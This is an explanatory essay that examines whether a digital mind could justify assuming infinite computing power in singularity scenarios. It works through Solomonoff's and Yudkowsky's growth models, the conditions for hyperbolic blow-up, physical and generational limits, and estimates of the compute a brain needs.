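# Digital Minds and the Assumption of Infinite Computing Power in Singularity Scenarios

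## What do "digital mind" and "infinite computing power" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines take over the work of improving machines, and progress speeds up until people can no longer follow or predict it. In some versions, this acceleration has no limit. Each generation of computers arrives sooner than the one before, and the computing power in the model reaches infinity on a definite date. Digital minds, minds that run as software on a computer, often do the engineering in these scenarios because a faster computer lets them think faster and design the next computer sooner.

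One objection to assuming infinite computing power is that no real machine could have it. But a digital mind might have no limit on how much it can think, in which case the assumption would make sense. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on what "computing power", "infinite" and "singularity" mean, since each term has more than one meaning in this literature.

### Digital minds

One way to make a digital mind would be to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. They call this an emulation, not a simulation, because the software has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of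 Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre.

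The other way is to build the mind as an AI system, without copying any particular brain. Definitions of "digital mind" differ. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether AI systems or brain simulations. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median probability of 90% that such systems are possible in principle, though the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead uses traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves the question of experience open. This wider definition is enough for questions about computing power, because a system that designs computer chips needs the same hardware whether or not it feels anything.

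On both routes, the mind's thinking is computation, and each step consists of physical operations in hardware that take time, storage and energy. The idea that a computer could do a brain's work rests on what Sandberg and Bostrom call the physical Church-Turing thesis: a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one step at a time on a tape as long as it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that emulating a brain is feasible. The physicist Roger Penrose is among those who reject the thesis for brains. He holds that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, an artificial mind might still be possible, but it would not be software on an ordinary computer.

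### Speed, memory and total computation

Strictly, computing power is the number of operations a machine performs per second. People also use the phrase more loosely to include how much the machine can store and how much computation it performs in total. The word "compute" is even looser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to mean the hardware, software and infrastructure for developing and running AI.

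AI computation is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A shop's scale performs one FLOP when it multiplies 1.35 kilograms of apples by a price of 2.40 per kilogram. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also counts assigning a value to such a number.

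FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a speed. People often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviation "FLOPS" can stand for either. In a discussion under the online post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, someone noted that the human brain uses about 10<sup>16</sup> "flops" and that training the language model GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> "flops", and asked why a system with ten million times the brain's computing power was not as intelligent as a person. The first figure is almost certainly a speed and the second a total. If both figures are right, training GPT-3 used as much computation as a brain performs in ten million seconds, or a little under four months.

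Computing power, strictly speaking, is a speed, and total computation is that speed multiplied by time. A slow machine can therefore match a fast one's total by running for longer. A mind that thought forever at a modest, fixed speed would do an unlimited amount of thinking without any increase in its computing power.

Memory is a separate requirement from processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which a single current graphics processor can manage. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor they use for comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, has at most 288 gigabytes. Holding the simulation in memory would therefore take four to seven of these chips, and data would have to move between them quickly enough. For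 brains of mammalian size, memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks. Commercial AI faces a similar constraint. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an index that compares AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

Quantities in this field vary so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 30-euro dinner costs one order of magnitude more than a 3-euro coffee, and a 300,000-euro flat costs five orders of magnitude more than the coffee. The scale is useful for large numbers, but a finite number remains finite no matter how many orders of magnitude it grows by.

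Effective compute is a more artificial quantity, since it counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual formula:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a system. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Similarly, if a new engine burns half as much fuel per kilometre, a car can go as far on 40 litres as it used to go on 80.

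*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between them, and better algorithms may have made training 5 to 50 times more efficient, so effective compute grew by something like five to six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that using a single multiplier for efficiency is a simplification, because the gain can depend on the size of the system. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A claim that effective compute has grown a millionfold is therefore partly about hardware and partly about how much compute older software would have needed, which is much harder to check.

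### Infinite, unbounded and effectively unlimited

People often use "infinite" for amounts that are only very large or that keep growing, so stricter terms are useful. A quantity is *actually infinite* if at some moment it is larger than every finite number. It is *unbounded* if it is finite at every moment but eventually exceeds any given limit. It is *effectively unlimited* if it is finite but so large that a given task never uses it up.

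The counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) show how close the first two can be. Each number is finite, but mathematicians treat the series as one finished collection, whose size is actually infinite because no finite number is large enough to count its members. A person counting aloud at one number per second would pass a million on the twelfth day and a billion after almost 32 years. If she never stopped, she would pass any number one could name, but her count would be unbounded rather than actually infinite, because at every moment she would have reached only a finite number.

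A computer whose owner can always add memory is like the person counting. If the owner adds one module every year, the memory keeps growing but is finite in every year. The tape of a Turing machine is usually understood in the same way. It never runs out, but after any number of steps the machine has used only a finite stretch of it.

Suppose, though, that the owner installs the first module in a year, the second in six months, the third in three months, and keeps halving the time. The endless series of modules then takes two years to install. The memory is finite at every moment before then, but at two years it would have to be larger than any finite size. Either a computer with infinite memory is possible, or the pattern must break down earlier. Scenarios with infinite computing power generally follow this pattern, including the one that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put into equations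 in 1985.

A pocket calculator is effectively unlimited for adding up groceries, even though it is neither infinite nor unbounded. If it has an eight-digit display, it cannot show a whole number above 99,999,999, and nobody can upgrade it. Someone adding up a national budget would hit that limit. Whether a machine's computing power is effectively unlimited therefore depends on the task.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

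A mathematical singularity, in the sense relevant here, is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. The formula 1/(1 − *t*), with *t* in years, gives 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and has no finite value at exactly one year. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises, and the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth is also unbounded, but it stays finite at every date. Something that doubles every year is about 10<sup>30</sup> times its original size after a century.

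The second meaning concerns foresight. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. It is hard to know from a recollection whether von Neumann meant the phrase in this mathematical sense, but if he did, he was describing a breakdown of pattern rather than an infinite quantity.

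*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the idea famous. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded", caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human. He wrote of an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth, as noted above, remains finite at every date. His singularity requires change too fast and strange for people to foresee, but not an infinite quantity.

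Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the unpredictability sense loose and the infinite sense very strict, and adopts one in between. His core sense is an intelligence explosion, an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In this scenario, a machine better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, that machine does the same, and intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. Chalmers treats whether anything goes to infinity along the way as a separate question.

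The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, keeps the word "singularity" for the infinite case and "explosion" for rapid growth. He also separates growth in computational resources from growth in intelligence, which gives four terms:

| What grows | Rapid growth | Infinite in finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Computational resources | speed explosion | speed singularity |
| Intelligence | intelligence explosion | intelligence singularity |

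In Hutter's terms, assuming infinite computing power means assuming a speed singularity. This does not by definition imply an intelligence singularity, or the reverse. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as logically independent, so either could in principle explode without the other. One drawback of Hutter's terms is that "computational resources" covers both speed and memory, and a machine can have plenty of one and too little of the other, as the mouse brain example shows.

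### Two readings of the question

The question was whether infinite computing power would make sense if a digital mind had no limit on how much it could think. It can be read in two ways.

On one reading, a digital mind creates infinite computing power by thinking without limit. It never runs out of ideas and keeps inventing better chips and software, so the speed of its machines goes to infinity. The question is then whether unlimited ideas would lead to unlimited operations per second, because a digital mind can only think with the hardware it already has.

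On the other reading, unlimited thinking is itself the infinite quantity whose meaning is in doubt. A digital mind's thinking is computation, so anyone who assumes a mind with no limit on its thinking has already assumed computation with no limit, and cannot then use the mind to explain where the computation comes from. On this reading, the phrase "no limit" needs examining, because it could mean infinitely many steps of thought by some date, thinking that continues forever at a finite speed, or just more thinking than the mind will ever need for any task.

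## Where does infinity enter singularity arguments?

The idea that thinking machines could drive computing power to infinity goes back to a short forecasting essay, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Solomonoff set out milestones for AI research, ending with a machine many times more capable than the whole community of computer scientists. He estimated how long the last stage would take with two equations, whose solution goes to infinity within a few years, at a date he called the "infinity point".

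### Solomonoff's infinity point

The model describes a community of computer scientists, all human at first, that grows as AI machines join it. It uses five symbols:

- *t* is time in years.
- *c* is the size of the community, people and machines together. It equals 1 at *t* = 0.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also equals 1 at *t* = 0.
- *R* is the rate of spending on AI machines. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines that match the whole human community.
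- *A* is a constant that sets how quickly a community of a given size makes computing cheaper.

The first equation is

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

which means that the community grows by as many machines as the money buys. The second is

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

where ln is the natural logarithm. In words, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff took computing power per dollar to double about every four years. With *c* fixed at 1, *A* must then be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Twice as many researchers would cut the doubling time to two years.

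Dividing the first equation by the second removes time. Since d(ln *x*) is d*x*/*x*, the result is d*c*/d*x* = *R*/(*Ac*), or *Ac* d*c* = *R* d*x*. Integrating both sides from the starting values gives *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 = *R*(*x* − 1). *Rx* therefore equals *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*, and the first equation becomes

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*

The infinity comes from the square. A larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, which makes the community grow more quickly, so the community's size enters its own growth rate twice. If the community's size had stayed at 1, *x* would have doubled every four years forever and remained finite at every date.

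The integral of 1/(*A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*) from *c* = 1 to infinity gives the date of the infinity point, and it is finite for any positive *R*. Direct integration puts each of Solomonoff's three published dates five to seven weeks earlier, which doesn't affect his argument.

| Spending rate *R* | Solomonoff's date (years) | Direct integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
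| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Lower spending postpones the infinity point but never removes it. Solomonoff used *R* = 0.1 for his own forecast. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so the 10,000 machines needed to match the community would have cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to 100 million, and a budget of ten million a year would then buy enough machines each year to match a tenth of the community. The infinity point would follow about 11 years later.

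He did not take this literally. In science, he wrote, infinities like this one usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and forecast at least 100-fold growth within the 11 years.

In his equations, though, the community reaches a hundredfold only shortly before it becomes infinite. With *R* = 0.1, it doubles after 5.3 years and is ten times its original size after 9.8. It reaches a hundredfold about six weeks before the infinity point, and a millionfold about six minutes before. Limiting the forecast to a factor of 100 therefore let Solomonoff avoid predicting infinity while changing the date by only about six weeks.

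Even the smaller claim requires very fast hardware progress. For *c* to reach 100, computing power per dollar has to rise to about 8,700 times its starting value, which means 13 doublings in 11 years. The old rate would have produced fewer than three. Solomonoff saw new technologies coming that could sustain progress for "several more orders of magnitude", but his forecast requires almost seven from 1985 onwards, with three before *t* = 0 and nearly four after it. He admitted that he had only a faith based on past performance for technologies nobody had yet discovered.

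### Yudkowsky's doubling series

In Solomonoff's model the researchers become more numerous. Another version of the argument makes them faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compressed it in 1996 into a few lines that Chalmers and Hutter both quote. It starts from Moore's law, here the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems do the research, they run on the computers they are improving. A doubling still takes two years of work, but a researcher who runs at twice the speed gets through two years of work in one calendar year. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the endless series has a finite sum:

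2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After *n* doublings, the speed is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times the original and 4/2<sup>*n*</sup> years remain. At the end of each doubling, the speed is therefore 4/(4 − *t*) times the original, where *t* is the number of years since the start. This is a hyperbola with no finite value at *t* = 4. Hutter notes that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

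Chalmers adds intelligence to the series. Suppose that each machine needs two subjective years (two years as the machine experiences them) to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Within four calendar years, there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. The doubling of speed matters much more than the 10%, because it halves the calendar time each successive generation takes, which is why infinitely many fit into four years.

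### When growth reaches infinity

Both models are versions of a more general equation. Let *I* be whatever is growing, such as computing power or the number of researchers, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*<sup>*p*</sup>

where *a* is a positive constant and *p* measures the strength of the feedback. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, set out the condition: *I* reaches infinity in finite time if *p* is greater than 1, and does not if *p* is 1 or less. When *p* is greater than 1 and *I* starts at *I*<sub>0</sub>, the date is

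*T* = *I*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*p*</sup>/(*a*(*p* − 1))

The curve through Yudkowsky's series has *p* = 2, *a* = 1/4 and a starting speed of 1, so the formula correctly gives four years. Solomonoff's equation also behaves like the *p* = 2 case once the community is large.

The dividing line is at 1 because of what happens to the doubling time. In this equation, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the results are as follows:

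| *p* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | about 290 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | about 30 years |
| 2 | half as long | 4 years |

At *p* = 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity, however fast it is. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Hyperbolic growth from the same starting point could be slower than this for decades and still overtake it.

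In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He found that any exponent above 1 produces one, although it arrives later the closer the exponent is to 1.

The economist Robin Hanson raised an early objection to the strength of the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument. On the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, he argued that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that extra intelligence was unnecessary, because a self-reinforcing Moore's law would outpace the difficulty of any task, no matter how that difficulty grew.

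This reply assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of work. If each doubling instead needs *g* times as much work as the last, the calendar time per doubling changes by a factor of *g*/2, because the researchers are twice as fast each time. The series sums to four years if *g* is 1, as Yudkowsky assumed, and to eight if *g* is 1.5. If *g* is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If *g* is larger, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Hanson's objection therefore applies to hardware as much as to intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of labour and capital. Whether the feedback in today's AI research is strong enough to pass the threshold is a separate, empirical question.

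Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Moravec's example is d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + ln *x*), starting from *x* = 1. Its solution is a double exponential, exp(e<sup>*t*</sup> − 1), which is finite at every date, though it grows from about 6 at *t* = 1 to about 600 at *t* = 2 and about 200 million at *t* = 3. Squaring the bracket brings back the singularity, with *x* reaching infinity at a finite time.

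Forethought gives a test for whether a model in which a quantity *A* grows at rate *f*(*A*) has a singularity. Near a given level of *A*, growing by one more unit takes time 1/*f*(*A*). The model has a singularity if and only if these times add up to a finite total over all levels from the start to infinity.

### How the series breaks

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, with no delay between inventing a better computer and using it. Real improvement comes in steps, because somebody has to design each machine, build it and use it to develop the next. Forethought calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that a model with steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date.

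In Yudkowsky's series, the required times soon become absurdly short. The 27th doubling takes about 0.94 seconds. Researchers running 67 million times as fast as the original ones would do their two years of thinking in that time, but they would also have to manufacture and install the new computers. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into the next 0.94 seconds.

The 110th doubling of speed would take about 10<sup>−25</sup> seconds. Light needs roughly 6 × 10<sup>−24</sup> seconds to cross a proton, about 60 times as long, so a signal could not cross one before the next doubling was due. By the end of the 110th doubling, speed would have risen by a factor of about 10<sup>33</sup>, which is enormous but finite. Limits on energy and matter may well stop the series sooner.

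A more ordinary minimum has the same effect. Suppose no generation can take less than a month, however clever the designers are. The first five doublings follow the original timetable and take just under four years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later one now take a month. Computing speed then doubles monthly, rising about 4,000-fold each year. This is an explosion by any normal standard, but the speed never becomes infinite.

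Forethought considers a minimum of this kind very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and developing a better method for training AI models might take months. Redesigning a program that manages a model's work might take only seconds. But the quick loops change only a small part of the system, so repeating them without improving the rest would probably soon stop helping.

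Growth can also hit a ceiling on the quantity itself. The smooth curve through Yudkowsky's series satisfies d*s*/d*t* = *s*<sup>2</sup>/4, where *s* is speed relative to the start. Adding a maximum speed *K* gives

d*s*/d*t* = (*s*<sup>2</sup>/4)(1 − *s*/*K*)

While *s* is much smaller than *K*, the last bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. As *s* approaches *K*, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the original speed, the two versions compare as follows:

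| Speed relative to the start | Without a ceiling (years) | With a ceiling of 1,000 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 3.98 |
| 990 | 3.996 | 4.04 |
| infinite | 4.00 | never |

At exactly four years, when the original model reaches infinity, the limited one has reached about 185. It climbs to 990 over the next two weeks and then levels off just below 1,000. Its graph is S-shaped, with a gentle start, an almost vertical middle and a flat top.

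Up to a hundredfold increase, the two curves differ by only about a week, so measurements of that growth could not show whether a ceiling lay ahead. Forethought makes the more general point that whether a process reaches infinity depends on its growth rate at every level, so measurements over a finite range cannot show whether it will. A hyperbolic model can still be useful even if it is wrong about infinity, because it could describe the middle of the S-curve well, and that part may cover many orders of magnitude if the ceiling is high.

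### Does anyone believe in the infinity?

I. J. Good does not mention infinity in his argument for an intelligence explosion. In the 1965 passage that Chalmers quotes, he concludes that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". His reasoning would not establish an infinity in any case, because a sequence of machines with abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on improves forever without reaching 2.

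Most later authors who discuss the infinity do not expect it to be reached. Chalmers says the doubling cannot continue indefinitely if current physics is right. He thinks speed and intelligence might still go as far as physics allows, and that this would be close enough to a mathematical singularity for the name to be reasonable. Hutter also expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense. In his account, computers cannot become more efficient once matter is computing as well as it possibly can, and no more can be built once the accessible matter runs out. He adds that today's machines are so far from these limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a fair approximation to a strict singularity.

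The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the term, rejects the infinite reading outright. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and where densities are large but not infinite. In the book's first chapter, in The Kurzweil Library, he writes that growth rates will be mathematically finite, though extreme enough to look like a rupture in history. He also accepts that the universe can support only a finite amount of computation.

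Recent work takes a similar view. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, describe hyperbolic growth as a possible result of AI systems improving AI research. They expect obstacles to reduce growth rates "far before hitting the singularity", although nobody knows when these obstacles will begin to matter. They also observe that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid take-off, including growth with no mathematical singularity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls the infinite progress in simplified models "of course implausible". Critics can also argue against the singularity hypothesis without targeting infinity. The philosopher Thorstad, for example, describes a singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history.

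*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and doubts that anyone in the field believes the modelled quantity will really become infinite, except where the infinity is harmless. For example, an AI system that makes one mistake in every hundred tasks averages a hundred tasks between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, but only because its reliability has reached 100%. Infinite computing power, by contrast, would mean infinitely many operations per second, and no change of units would make that harmless.

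Yudkowsky's messages to the Extropians come closest to literally asserting infinite computing power. In the reply to Hanson, he wrote that "computer power goes to infinity" four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. Two days later, under the same subject line, Leitl (1996) objected that the technological singularity differed from a mathematical one and was only a fuzzy picture of a future too different to predict.

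Yudkowsky repeated the claim that month in a message introducing the idea to a newcomer. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, used doublings of 18 months, which sum to three years, and dated the singularity to about 2025. A few lines later, he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. He presumably meant that real growth runs out of room, as bacterial growth does, but that intelligent machines might get around some of the obstacles. So even here it is hard to say how literally he meant the infinity. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky later marked the web essay containing the doubling series as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. On his website, Yudkowsky now disowns everything he wrote in 2002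 or earlier.

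## Would digitising a mind free its thinking from limits?

A mind that ran as software would still be limited by the computer it ran on. Unlike a brain, it would not tire, age or have to fit inside a skull, which is one reason someone might suppose that its thinking could be unlimited.

### The circularity problem

The difficulty takes four steps to state:

1. A digital mind's thinking is computation, and some piece of hardware performs it.
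2. Software cannot perform more operations per second than its hardware does.
3. A digital mind therefore cannot think faster than its hardware allows.
4. If there is to be no limit on how fast it thinks, the hardware must already have unlimited computing power.

It is circular to defend infinite computing power by pointing to a digital mind with unlimited thoughts, because a digital mind thinks by computing, and unlimited thoughts would already require unlimited computation. If the mind's thinking were not computation, it would not be a digital mind. Even at a modest pace, a mind that thinks forever needs a computer that runs forever.

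A digital mind might try to get around its computing limits by building faster computers inside a virtual world. Hutter considers a virtual society with fixed computing resources, whose inhabitants could duplicate objects easily but would find it hard or impossible to build faster virtual computers, because the real computer has to carry out all the computation. Suppose the real machine performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and needs ten of them to simulate each operation of the virtual one. The virtual computer could then never exceed 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, even if everything else in its world stopped. Hutter expects such a society to keep inventing things, but he finds an intelligence explosion implausible there, even with better algorithms.

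### Designing a better computer

However, the hardware can change. A digital mind could design a faster computer, move to it, and design the next one there. This isn't circular, because each computer runs the mind that designs the next. Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's models both work this way.

The loop makes each computer faster than the last, but if the first computer is finite and each speedup is finite, every computer in the sequence is finite. Reaching infinite computing power would take infinitely many generations in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series, and an endless supply of ideas does not guarantee that. In Hutter's account, the digital minds supply blueprints, but factories in the physical world still have to make the machines.

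The gains from better software are also limited. If a program needs a trillion operations for a task, a better one might need a million or even a thousand, but none can need fewer than one. The gain on that task therefore can't exceed a factor of a trillion. Larger tasks may allow larger gains, but each gain is still finite.

### What a digital mind gains

Digitisation would still make a great difference. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. The table below adds the hardware each one uses.

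| Advantage | What it allows | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds, as language models already do | Fast connections and, for physical tasks, suitable sensors |
| Internal processing speed | Taking the same steps faster, or more steps side by side | Faster processors, or more of them |
| Working memory | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Memory, and fast access to it |
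| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, possibly without stopping | Another computer |
| Lossless copying | Backing up a mind, pausing it, or running many copies with the same memories | Storage, and computing power for every running copy |
| Shared experience | Replaying one copy's experience to train others, or pooling what similar copies learn | Storage and fast links |

A digital mind could also be edited, because its code can be changed in ways a brain cannot. Genewein and colleagues imagine turning one copy into a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience, then running as many copies of the specialist as people need and pausing them afterwards without permanent loss.

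Digitising a mind also has drawbacks. Analogue computation, which works with continuous quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. A copy of a mind sometimes can't learn to make decisions from another copy's recorded experience alone, because it did not choose the actions itself. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that because people exchange information so slowly, they have to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine with fast connections might not need such models, and so might never develop them.

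All six advantages grow as computers improve, but they use computing power rather than create it. For example, a company with one digital engineer could have a thousand within a day, but only if it had the hardware to run them all.

### How much computing power does a brain need?

How many digital minds a computer could run, and how fast, depends on what one mind needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, investigated this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

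- Work out the cost of modelling the brain's neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply, together with the physical minimum energy for erasing information, to set an upper bound.
- Use the amount of communication within the brain as a guide.

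Carlsmith relied most on the first method, which gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is necessary at under 10%. He assumed the right software was available, though he thought it might be very hard to write.

Other estimates vary far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found published figures from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. One reason is that researchers were estimating different things. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, which a program can do by its own methods. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, so the computing power it needs depends on how much detail matters. The participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible,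 and these need about 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron rises quickly with the model's level of detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest common model, which adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, needs 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. A model that follows the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, this means roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s at the bottom of the range and 10<sup>17</sup> near the top. Synapses often need more computation than neurons, and dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies the total again. But updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude.

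Newer work has not settled how much computing power an emulation needs, because nobody yet knows which details it can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and repeat the full range from Sandberg and Bostrom's study, 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10<sup>16</sup> as a convenient unit, with a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, on the grounds that the question has no canonical answer.

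Simulations have reached the size of a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen, at 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. That rate depends partly on how fast the simulation runs compared with a living brain, so it isn't an estimate of what a brain needs. The simulation was not an emulation, because the program generated the individual connections at random, guided by brain scans, and never changed their strengths, so the simulated brain could not learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a true emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

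The choice of estimate has large practical consequences. The AI company xAI's original 100,000-chip Colossus cluster had a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. That could run 100,000 minds at human speed if each needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but only one mind at a tenth of human speed if it needs 10<sup>21</sup>. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, covering the 15 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest requirements would take about 85 years. Although every estimate is finite, the uncertainty could shift the arrival of affordable emulations by decades.

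### A 10,000-fold speed-up?

A computer that can run a mind might run it much faster than a brain does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a factor of 10,000 on existing transistors. A mind at that speed would live through a year in about 53 minutes.

The calculation compares switching speeds. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by the supplement's figures, fire about a hundred times a second. Even at only a billion switches a second, the ratio is ten million. On the supplement's assumption that imitating one nerve impulse takes 1,000 transistor operations, each depending on the last, the ratio falls to 10,000.

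A thousand consecutive steps per impulse is meant to be generous, but the figure also assumes that all the neurons work at the same time. At hundreds of transistors per neuron, a human brain would need tens of trillions just to record which neurons were firing. The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. According to the supplement, there is no consensus on how many transistors this takes, though it would be surprising if it needed well over 1,000 further consecutive steps. The simplest version of the design also has its rules built into the circuits, so it could not learn. The supplement gives the number as an illustration of what physics permits, not a forecast for detailed brain simulations.

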